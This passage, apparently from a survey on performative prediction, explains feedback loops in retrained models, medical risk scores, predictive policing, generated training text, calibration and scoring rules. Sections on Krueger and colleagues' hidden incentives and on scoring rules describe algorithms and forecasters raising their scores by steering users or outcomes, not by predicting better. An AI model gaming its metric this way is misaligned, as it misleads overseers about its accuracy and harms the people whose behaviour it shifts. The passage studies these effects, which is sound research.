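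With β = 1.5, predictions for the 10-minute video grew without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, the first three predictions are 5, 8.75 and 11.6 minutes, and later ones approach 20. However, people watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes when the platform predicts 20, so the predictions settle at half the actual watch time.

Hardt concludes that retraining can recover the ranking of videos by quality even if it gets the absolute numbers wrong. He says that if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining gap, so closing 90% of the gap takes 22 rounds.

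The result also relies on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Hardt's equations allow β to vary, and the ranking can then be wrong. For example, the prediction for a video worth 10 minutes with a β of 0.5 approaches 20 minutes, while the prediction for a video worth 8 minutes with a β of 0.7 approaches 26.7, so the platform ranks the worse video first. Some videos probably gain more from promotion than others, so this seriously limits the optimistic conclusion.

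### Measuring feedback from three successive models

A single round of validation can't reveal the feedback, but Hardt proves that three successive models are enough to measure it in his basic set-up. Suppose they predict 10, 15 and 17.5 minutes for the same video. The prediction rose by 5 and then by 2.5. Without regularisation, the ratio of these changes is β, so β = 2.5 / 5 = 0.5. The stable part is 15 − 0.5 × 10 = 10 minutes, and the stable prediction is 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. The platform could deploy that prediction without further retraining. If it regularises the model, it has to multiply the ratio by 1 + δ to get β.

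The calculation needs precise models. If sampling error could make each prediction half a minute too high or too low, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.875. The ratio is easiest to measure early on, because the changes shrink as the models converge but the noise does not.

Outside drift is a more serious problem. Suppose the predictions have no effect, but people have more free time each month, so the average watch time rises from 10 minutes to 15 and then 17.5. Retraining gives the same three models as before, and the formula again gives β = 0.5, although the true value is 0. Hardt shows that when the stable part or the strength of feedback changes over time, the second change includes extra terms, and the ratio no longer isolates β. A fourth model could expose some kinds of drift, but not drift that slows down at the same rate as feedback would. Liley and colleagues find the same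 difficulty with records from earlier versions of a medical score, because an old model's errors could come from drift or from intervention.

### A validation score that approaches perfection

Feedback can make validation scores rise even when a model has learned nothing new about the world. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) demonstrates this in a simulation based on Boston house prices. A website estimates the price of each house. With some probability the buyer and seller settle on a price close to the estimate, and otherwise the house sells for its original price in the dataset. After every 20 sales, the system drops the oldest records, tunes a new model by cross-validation on three quarters of the remaining ones and tests it on the other quarter.

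When most users followed the estimates closely, R² on the held-out houses rose towards 1. Earlier versions of the model had influenced those houses' prices, although the test met the usual standard because the current model had never seen them. When fewer than half of users followed the estimates, R² sometimes failed to reach 1 and could fall.

This result depends a lot on Khritankov's assumption that agreed prices vary around the estimate in proportion to the model's own error. As the error falls, prices move closer to the estimates, which reduces the error again. Real buyers might not behave like this, but there is some evidence from real sales. Adam and colleagues (2022) cite an analysis of the estimates published by Zillow, a US property website, which found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate.

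Khritankov suggests running a simple baseline model alongside the main one. If the baseline keeps getting more accurate although nobody has improved the method, feedback is a possible cause, but the market might also have become more predictable for other reasons.

### False alarms that come true

In the palliative-care example described earlier, a false alarm leads to the death it predicted. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with data on 31,269 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, about 10% of whom died. The simulation works like this:

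1. Train a model and choose a cut-off with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning that it flags 20% of the patients who in fact survived.
2. Apply the model to a new batch of patients.
3. For each survivor the model flags, change the recorded outcome to death with a probability equal to the clinicians' trust in the model.
4. Update the model on the altered records, choose a new cut-off that gives a false positive rate of 20% on the records so far, and repeat.

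With full trust, the false positive rate on untouched test data kept growing with the number of updates. A simplified calculation helps explain why. Suppose the model always ranks patients in the same order, and the hospital uses only the latest batch to set the cut-off. Of 900 patients who would survive with normal care, the model flags 180, who then die. The records now contain 720 survivors. To flag 20% of these, the hospital lowers the cut-off until it includes another 144 patients. In the next batch, the model therefore flags 324 of 900 such patients, or 36%. The rate rises to 49% after another update and 59% after a third, while the hospital's records show 20% every time it sets the cut-off.

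AUC doesn't reveal this because the model still ranks patients in the same order. In one experiment with logistic regression, the AUC on the untouched test data stayed stable through 50 updates while the false positive rate kept rising. The hospital would not have untouched data for new patients anyway. Its records would show that the flagged patients did die, so the model could appear to be improving.

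AUC did fall in another experiment, which used random forests (models that average many decision trees). A random forest trained on the earliest data and never updated did worse than one updated on clean records, but better than one updated on records containing feedback. So AUC sometimes falls when feedback damages a model, but not always, and a hospital that sees no change in AUC can't conclude that its model is undamaged.

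The best way to update a model also depends on why the data are changing. Earlier work on similar intensive-care data had recommended retraining on only the most recent year, which helps the model adapt quickly when the hospital changes its record system. When feedback caused the change, this was one of the worst methods because it discards the older records that the model has not affected. Retraining on all the data slowed the rise in false positives.

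Adam and colleagues also varied how much the simulated clinicians trusted the model. When clinicians followed only some of the predictions, the false positive rate rose more slowly. In another version, trust fell as the model's false positive rate on the original training data rose. This helped with one type of model but not with random forests, whose cut-off rose so much that they flagged fewer patients in the original data. The clinicians therefore trusted them more.

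To limit the damage, the team tried leaving suspect records out of the updates. Leaving out every patient the model had flagged worked best, and did almost as well as removing only the false records. But in this dataset, leaving out those patients improved AUC even without feedback, so the method may not work as well elsewhere. In the 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues found that a stricter initial cut-off also helped. The cut-off with the best initial score on a common measure had a false positive rate of 19%. A cut-off with a rate of 9% scored slightly worse at first but led to better models in later years.

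The 2020 study was presented as a worst-case analysis, and its assumptions are harsh. In the simulation, when clinicians fully trust the model, every patient wrongly moved to palliative care dies. The simulation also leaves out patients saved by a correct warning, who would make the model look worse. The study shows how a dangerous loop could escape notice, but it does not estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

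### Police patrols and recorded crime

A loop can also arise when predictions affect only what gets recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends one officer each day to one of two areas, A or B. An urn of balls, with one colour for each area, represents the crime records. Each day, the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds an incident there, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

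Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each area. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of visiting A | Area visited | Incident found? | Balls afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | yes | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | yes | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 75% | A | no | 3, 1 |
| 4 | 75% | B | yes | 3, 2 |
| 5 | 60% | A | yes | 4, 2 |

On day 6, the officer has a 67% chance of visiting A, even if both areas have the same amount of crime. The urn contains no information about what the officer would have found in the other area.

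If crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols in each area is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one area ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. Cross-validation would not reveal the mistake, because if 90% of the records come from A, a model that predicts 90% of incidents there will match the held-out records very well.

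When crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues use an example where the chance of finding an incident is 10% in A and 11% in B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 52% of them. In the urn, B's share of the balls tends towards 100%, because B gains more from each visit and gets more visits as its share grows.

Patrols can be extremely slow to approach this limit, though. If we ignore luck, B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If the counts started equal, A's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B got 90% of the patrols. For two areas this similar, early luck matters much more than the eventual limit. The process is faster when the rates differ more or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol, a commercial system that several US police forces have used.

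Ensign and colleagues simulated police patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime and letting old records expire. In one comparison, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of patrols but eventually received all of them. Adding crimes that residents report partly corrects this, since the model assumes that these reports don't depend on where the police go. With reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share.

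The paper's correction removes some of the discovered incidents from the records. If A receives 90% of the patrols, the force ignores 90% of the incidents officers discover in A and 10% of those in B. With equal crime rates, A then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of its rate to the records and B contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so the extra patrols no longer inflate A's share of the records. Giving each incident a weight that falls as patrols increase would have a similar effect without discarding data. In simulations, the corrected urns came close to the right shares. Filtering PredPol's input the same way also brought its predictions close on average, though they remained noisy.

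The correction works only if officers find crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime reporting varies by area and type of crime, and that their solution might fail without this assumption. The correction also can't provide information about an area that officers never visit. The urn model doesn't account for patrols deterring crime, because its crime rates are fixed. If patrols did prevent some offences in A, the corrected records would describe A's crime rate with patrols, much as the retrained hospital model described the risk of treated patients.

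### Training on generated text

Language models can be part of a similar loop, because developers train them partly on text from the web, and earlier models wrote some of that text. Researchers call the resulting damage model collapse, although Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, each new model learned only from the output of the previous one. With a small language model, the error on real text rose and then levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's, and later models began to produce text that the first would never have produced. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers don't discard all their old data each time they train a model. They cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which found that the error stops growing if developers add generated text to the existing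 data instead of replacing that data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) likewise describes keeping some of the human-written data as a simple remedy. Hardt gives a mathematical reason for this. If 10% of the training text in each round is fresh, high-quality human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by 10% a round. His equations assume unlimited data, so they leave out the sampling errors that contribute to collapse, and they imply that a model trained only on its own output would never change. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the worst predictions avoidable, but they take seriously the risk that models will lose rare kinds of text.

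## What accuracy after deployment does and does not show

Monitoring a model's accuracy after deployment doesn't show whether the model is improving outcomes. Unlike old data, live data contain the effects of deployment, so live accuracy often changes when outcomes do. But as in the earlier 1,000-patient example, accuracy can rise because patients are dying or fall because they are being saved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that although US and European regulators plan to have medical AI monitored after deployment, their guidance seems to focus on predictive performance.

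### Radiotherapy for the wrong patients

In an April 2025 paper in *Patterns*, van Amsterdam and colleagues begin with a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment, but they are the patients it was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

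Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy:

| | Slow-growing tumours (500 patients) | Fast-growing tumours (500 patients) | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 70% | 40% | – | – |
| Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | 70% | 40% | 0.65 | 0.225 |
| Survival under the new policy | 70% | 20% | 0.75 | 0.205 |

Another 100 patients die within six months, and both scores improve. The model already ranked the patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and their earlier deaths make the ranking more accurate.

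The hospital's policy is plausible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which is meant partly to stop doctors from overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, on the assumption that more treatment would not help them.

### When a change in AUC indicates harm

The paper calls a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse with the model than under the old policy. It calls a model self-fulfilling, in a special sense of the term, if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. The radiotherapy model meets both definitions.

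To find out when this happens, van Amsterdam and colleagues make some strong assumptions. The model uses a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. The old policy treated either everyone or no one, and the new policy treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, deployment changes the treatment of only one of the two groups. The other group's outcomes stay where they were, so AUC rises if the gap between the groups widens and falls if it narrows. Anyone who knows which group's treatment changed can then work out whether that group is now better or worse off:

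| Who gets the treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | harmful | beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | beneficial | harmful |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | beneficial | harmful |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | harmful | beneficial |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the top row. Half of the table's entries contradict the usual view that a rise in AUC is a good sign.

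If the treatment helps everyone, whether AUC rises or falls depends only on whom the hospital treats. Treating patients with a good prognosis widens the gap, so AUC rises. This happens whether the hospital has extended the treatment to these patients, which helps them, or withdrawn it from high-risk patients, which harms them. Treating high-risk patients narrows the gap, so AUC falls. A hospital that knows the treatment helps everyone can therefore identify harm from its own policy, and AUC adds no information about harm. The table is more useful when nobody knows whether the treatment helps the group whose care has changed.

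None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on the old data. A model with an excellent validation score, even at several outside hospitals, is as likely to meet them as a model with a poor score.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations to see whether the effect would be large enough to matter, which a theorem can't establish. They varied how strongly the feature and the treatment affected the outcome, and kept only the settings in which the treatment helped on average, since regulators rarely approve any other kind. Some harmful models still had a higher AUC after deployment, sometimes by more than 0.1. This happened even when the treatment was about equally effective in both groups, as well as when it helped one group and harmed the other. The simulations used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

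The assumption about the old policy matters a great deal. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, and deployment then changes the care of both groups. Suppose a hospital used to give a drug to a random half of its 200 high-risk patients and a random half of its 800 low-risk patients. It now gives the drug to every high-risk patient and to nobody else. Here are two drugs it might be using:

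| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients' death rate, untreated and treated | 60%, 20% | 60%, 40% |
| Low-risk patients' death rate, untreated and treated | 10%, 6% | 10%, 2% |
| AUC before and after | 0.71, 0.58 | 0.78, 0.68 |
| Deaths before and after | 144, 120 | 148, 160 |

AUC falls with both drugs, but the new policy prevents 24 deaths with drug A and causes 12 with drug B. The hospital has to count deaths to tell the two cases apart. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave mixed policies like this one to future work, and they recommend the table only for judging models that a hospital has already deployed without proper evaluation. Changes in the patients or their care that the model did not cause would also invalidate the table, because they can move AUC in either direction.

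### Calibration before and after

A calibration check would have detected the change in radiotherapy, because the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% of them now survive. But miscalibration doesn't show that the change was bad. If a new treatment had raised their survival to 60%, the model would have been wrong by the same amount.

A model that stays well calibrated may look safer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, however, that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the new policy has not changed how often the outcome occurs in either group. The reasoning is short:

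1. The new policy treats the two groups differently, so the model must give them different predictions. Call these a and b.
2. The model was calibrated on the old data, so the outcome occurred with frequency a in one group and b in the other.
3. The model is still calibrated, so the frequencies are still a and b.
4. By the policy formula, a group's frequency can stay the same only if its treatment didn't change or the treatment has no effect on it.

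A model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions, at least as far as the predicted outcome goes. A version of this holds for models with any number of features. When a model is calibrated, its average prediction equals the overall frequency of the outcome. If the mix of patients hasn't changed, the average prediction hasn't changed either, so a model that predicts death has left the overall death rate the same. Some patients may have gained while others with the same prediction lost. A hospital that bought a model to reduce deaths should therefore worry if the model is still perfectly calibrated a year later.

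But a model can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts. Suppose radiotherapy had done nothing for patients with fast-growing tumours. Their survival would have stayed at 40% when the hospital withdrew the treatment, and the model would have remained calibrated. Five hundred people would have avoided its side effects, which is what the hospital wanted. The theorem covers only one outcome, but doctors usually weigh several when choosing a treatment.

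The theorem also compares outcomes after deployment with past outcomes, but the relevant comparison is with what would have happened without the model. Suppose a new infection would have raised the death rate from 20% to 30%, but doctors using the model keep it at 20%. The model is calibrated before and after deployment, and its use has saved one patient in ten. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that nothing else changes, but a hospital can't assume that about its own records.

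### Can a public forecast be right?

A model may also be calibrated after deployment because its predictions already account for how people will respond to them. A hospital could predict a 20% death rate for a group of patients because it expects doctors to treat them. Economists and social scientists have long disagreed about whether such forecasts are possible.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that many of Oskar Morgenstern's colleagues in the 1920s hoped to chart the economy's course with new statistical methods. Morgenstern thought that people's response to an authoritative economic forecast would invalidate it. He thought this problem set social events apart from natural ones and that economic theory and statistics alone could not overcome it.

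In 1954, two papers proved that a public forecast can come true. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon about elections, where a forecast may attract voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the trailing candidate (the underdog effect). Suppose a candidate's share of the vote will be

R(ŷ) = 75% − ¼ŷ,

where ŷ is the share that a pollster publicly forecasts. Confident supporters stay at home, so a higher forecast lowers the vote. If the pollster forecasts 70%, the candidate gets 57.5%. If the pollster forecasts 57.5%, the candidate gets 60.6%. But if the pollster forecasts 60%, the candidate gets exactly 60%.

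A forecast that equals the result it produces is called a fixed point of R. One exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A forecast of 0% can't be higher than its result, and a forecast of 100% can't be lower than its result, so the two must be equal at some point as the forecast moves from 0% to 100%.

This refutes the claim that public forecasts must always fail, but Morgenstern was partly right. The pollster has to know R to find the 60%, and polls from elections without published forecasts contain no information about R.

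There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these forecasts would be exactly right. A newspaper that forecast 90% for many banks like this one would be perfectly calibrated, but most of the banks would suffer runs that a forecast of 10% could have prevented.

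### Finding a calibrated forecast

The 1954 proofs did not give a practical way to find the fixed point, and they assumed that the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Many organisations act on a cut-off instead. For example, a school may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast across that threshold makes the outcome jump.

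Perdomo removes both limits by letting the model randomise its predictions. The hospital in the earlier example treats any group whose predicted risk is above 40%. Its death rate is 20% for treated patients and 60% for untreated patients, so no single prediction is right. But if the model predicts either 40% or 40.1% at random for each patient, half of the patients get treatment and the overall death rate is 40%, almost exactly the average prediction.

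Perdomo's general method produces forecasts that pass a list of tests. Each test weights cases by their features and forecasts, and the forecasts pass if the weighted average of outcome minus forecast is close to zero. With suitable weights, for example, a test can check whether forecasts are too low for women over 60. He calls a predictor that passes all the tests "performatively multicalibrated".

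To build one, he starts with K29, an algorithm by Vovk and colleagues that forecasts one case at a time and receives each outcome before forecasting the next. For each candidate forecast p, K29 adds up its past errors, giving the most weight to cases with similar features and forecasts close to p. It then chooses a p at which the total is zero, or predicts 0% or 100% if all the errors point one way. After n cases, there are n versions of the predictor, and the finished predictor picks one at random for each forecast.

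The method's error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of forecasts. The method works however people respond to the forecasts, as long as the forecasts affect only the outcomes, not the features. It doesn't overcome the limits of old data, though, because people have to respond to each forecast before the algorithm can learn from the result.

The hospital case shows why calibration may not be worth pursuing: 40% of the patients die under the randomised predictions, which are almost perfectly calibrated, but only 20% die under the miscalibrated prediction of 41%.

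### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Perdomo also gives an example, with no features, in which calibrated forecasts are about as inaccurate as forecasts can be. The outcome occurs one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point less often if the forecast is higher. So a forecast of 50% leads to a frequency of 51%, while a forecast of 50.1% leads to 49.1%.

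Choosing between these two forecasts at random gives an average forecast of 50.05% and an average frequency of 50.05%. Here is how this compares with other forecasts:

| Forecast | Frequency of the outcome | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or 50.1%, at random | 50.05% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 79% | 0.166 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |

The randomised forecast has an error of 0.25, the largest possible in this example. This equals the variance of the outcome, so the forecast explains none of that variance. Someone who saw only the data might still think that the forecaster had done well and that the event was as unpredictable as a coin toss.

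Perdomo proves that the randomised forecast passes every test whose weights vary continuously with the forecast, provided the two forecasts are close enough together. A test that separated forecasts of 50% from forecasts of 50.1% would show that one is a percentage point too low and the other a point too high. But an analyst with real data would need roughly 10,000 cases of each to detect a one-point error with any confidence, and would normally put both forecasts in the same bin of a calibration plot.

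The forecast of 100% is also wrong by one point, but its squared error is 25 times smaller. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which achieves a low deployed risk by fitting the current data well, from steering, which achieves it by moving the data to where they are easier to predict. The low error of the 100% forecast comes entirely from steering.

The distinction helps explain why performative stability and performative optimality differ. An analyst can check whether a model is stable by refitting on the latest data and seeing whether the new model does better on that data. Perdomo proves that multicalibrated forecasts pass this check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, in which nothing we hear challenges what we believe. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower deployed risk. An analyst has no comparable check for optimality,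 because it also depends on models that nobody has deployed.

Optimality isn't a good goal in itself either. In the example, forecasts of 0% and 100% are equally optimal, but if the outcome is dropping out of school, one leads to 1% of students dropping out and the other to 99%. An organisation that cares which happens has to include the outcome in its objective, and Perdomo notes that the loss function can be chosen to do this.

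### Choosing models by their live accuracy

A company that tests several models on live users and keeps the most accurate one may unintentionally favor a model that makes its data easier to predict. Suppose a news site has 500 users whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time and 500 whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. If all users visit equally often, overall accuracy is 75%. If a new model drives away half of the less predictable users, overall accuracy rises to 80%, although the model predicts nobody's clicks any better.

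Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning algorithm will change the data to improve a model's score. They say an incentive to do this is present if changing the data would improve the score, and hidden if the algorithm behaves as though the incentive weren't there. They worry that a routine change to the training procedure could reveal a hidden incentive.

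The simplest test has a model predict two random numbers, A and B, at each step. Both average 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a model that always predicts 0 for both has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A model that always predicts 0 for A and just over 0.5 for B has an expected error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 after the first step. Its predictions for B are worse, but its total error is lower because it now predicts A perfectly.

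Models trained the ordinary way almost never learned this trick. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce the error on the current step, and predicting 0.5 for B increases that error. The team then added population-based training, a common method for tuning a model's settings. It trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Any copy that happened to predict more than 0.5 for B soon had an easier task, scored well and was copied. With large populations, the models often ended up using the trick, even though nobody had changed the definition of a good prediction.

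In another test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point but raised its next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect. With population-based training, which selects between copies of the program, it often learned to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, sometimes did so without such selection, and in three of five runs it was still cooperating 80–90% of the time. The program rarely changed its choice, so it tended to be cooperating when the rewards from earlier cooperation arrived, and it credited them to the current choice. An algorithm set to ignore future rewards can therefore still learn behavior that increases them.

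The team also simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article made them more interested in it, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The model was trained to predict clicks, and in half of the runs, population-based training selected the most accurate of 20 copies at regular intervals. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. When the team compared models of equal accuracy, selection was associated with larger changes in the users if accuracy was above 60% and smaller changes if it was below.

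The simulation shows that choosing models by accuracy can make a recommender's effect on its users larger. It can't show that real recommenders change their users, because the researchers built that effect into it. A company that keeps whichever model does best with live users makes the same kind of selection by hand, though usually with fewer models and less often.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, a remedy that rotates models through separate copies of the environment. A model that makes its users more predictable is then moved to another copy, so the next model benefits instead. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training in both simple tests, although with ten models and very frequent selection, programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the news simulation, the most realistic of the three tests. A company that rotates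 its models between groups of users therefore cannot assume that this solves the problem.

### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

Experts who are paid for accurate forecasts have a similar incentive. A scoring rule sets the reward for each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if experts maximize their expected reward by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper if lower scores earn more. But this guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most work on scoring rules still relies on it.

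*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that when a forecast affects the outcome, an inaccurate forecast can score better than an accurate one. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a public forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way towards the number forecast. An expert who says 80% will be exactly right, with an expected squared error (Brier score) of 0.16. An expert who says 90% raises the chance to 82% and has an expected squared error of 0.154. By Chan's formula, 90% gives the lowest expected Brier score, even though it is eight points too high.

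The size of the exaggeration follows a simple rule. If p is the forecast and f(p) the resulting probability, the expected squared error is

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is how much the probability moves for each unit of change in the forecast. In Chan's example, this is 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.08. The same rule explains the coin example, where the model with the lowest deployed risk predicted 83% when the frequency was 77%. If forecasts are self-defeating, f′(p) is negative and the expert does better by staying too close to 50%.

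Other proper scoring rules have the same problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores higher. If the response to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0. In their simulations of 948 random responses, each with five possible outcomes, the distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the true probabilities (the square root of the sum of squared gaps) averaged 0.10.

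In their bank-run example, the incentive is alarming:

| Forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster paid by the Brier score would earn the most by announcing that a bank run is certain, even though an honest forecast of 10% is also possible and would probably keep the bank safe.

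Chan suggests auditing experts and fining them according to how far their forecast was from the original probability. If the fine is the squared gap, the expert in the 80% example will say about 84% instead of 90%. The exaggeration disappears completely only if the client pays a flat fee and relies on the fine alone. But the auditor would need to know the original probability, and Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

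Another option is to design a better scoring rule. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the highest-scoring forecast as close to honest as the client likes, but the rewards become extremely uneven. If the probability moves half a point for each point the forecast moves, and the client wants an error of at most 0.01 (measured as in the simulation), their rule makes accuracy about 360 times more important when the true probability is two thirds than when it is one half. They prove that every rule that achieves this kind of precision has a similar problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

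They also consider removing the reward for steering. Ordinary retraining does this because each new forecast only has to fit the latest outcomes. When retraining converges, it reaches an honest forecast. Prediction markets come close to this if each trader is too small to move the price much. Nobody in such a process chooses between fixed points, so the result depends on where the process starts. A newspaper that first puts the chance of a bank run at 55% and keeps correcting itself will end up at 10%, while one that starts at 65% will end up at 90%. Both final forecasts are equally well calibrated and have the same squared error of 0.09.

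## What recorded predictions can reveal without an experiment

An organisation that uses a model can log each case's features, the prediction its staff saw and the outcome. Even without an experiment, an analyst can sometimes use this log to estimate how the predictions changed the outcomes. Success depends less on the number of cases than on whether similar people received different predictions or different treatment.

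### Before and after

Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is the obvious method, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model caused a change. If a hospital's readmission rate falls from 20% to 17% in the year it starts using a model, the model may have prevented some readmissions, or the winter may have been mild. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) note in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish a change the model caused from any other change. Changes from other causes can also hide the model's effect, as the new infection did in the earlier example, where the death rate stayed at 20%.

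Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both causes into one equation. At time t, the data come from the mixture

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, P_t is a part that changes for outside reasons, and α_t is the outside part's share. With α at one half, the hospital's 17% could be 0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × 20%, in which case the model produced the whole improvement. It could equally be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 14%, in which case the model did nothing. The overall rate is the same.

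Lee and Zrnic study how well retraining works when both parts are present, without trying to estimate either one. They find that the outside part dilutes the feedback, so retraining can tolerate a stronger response to the model. In the earlier video example, predictions grew without limit when β was 1.5. If half the viewers ignored the platform's ranking, β would in effect be 0.75, and the predictions for a 10-minute video would settle at 40 minutes. But the outside part also makes the stable model move whenever P_t does, and the extra loss from chasing it can grow with the total distance it moves. Retraining therefore works well when outside drift is slow and badly when it is erratic. Even if a hospital's retrained models stay accurate, it can't tell from that how much of the drift it caused, and drift can also distort the β calculated from successive models.

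An analyst can avoid part of this problem by comparing people who received different predictions in the same month, since they all had the same winter. But people with different predictions usually have different features too.

### Two explanations for the same records

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when an analyst can separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it. The quantity they want is

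M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if they were given prediction ŷ. An analyst who knew M could evaluate a new model before deploying it, by putting the new model's predictions in place of ŷ.

The difficulty is that a deployed model usually gives only one prediction for each x. For example, let x be the number of payments a borrower missed last year, and let a bank's model predict a default rate of ŷ = 6x per cent. The actual default rate, y, might follow either of these rules:

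y = 6x (the prediction has no effect);
y = 3x + ½ŷ (a higher prediction brings a higher interest rate, which causes some defaults).

Since ŷ is 6x, both rules give y = 6x. Among borrowers with five missed payments, the model predicts a 30% default rate and 30% default, whichever rule is true. If the bank switched to a new model that predicts 10% for the same borrowers, 30% would still default under the first rule, but only 20% would under the second. The analyst can't tell which rule is true from more records of the old model, and logging ŷ doesn't help because it can already be calculated from x.

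Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, in general, if the prediction is a fixed function of the features, the data don't determine M without further assumptions. They also calculate the error from ignoring the effect. When the effect is linear and the loss is squared error, switching models increases the loss by the square of the effect's strength times the average squared gap between the old and new predictions. For the borrowers above, a strength of ½ and a gap of 20 points make the old forecast wrong by 10 points.

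Giving the logged predictions to a new model as an extra feature can increase its error. The team took census data on income, added an effect of the predictions on the outcome with a known strength, and generated 200,000 training cases under one predictor. They then tested on cases generated under a very different predictor, which they had trained on shuffled incomes. When the original predictor was a fixed linear function of the features, the new model attributed the entire outcome to the logged predictions. Its error on the test cases was high however weak the effect was, and higher than that of a model that ignored the predictions.

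### Conditions that separate them

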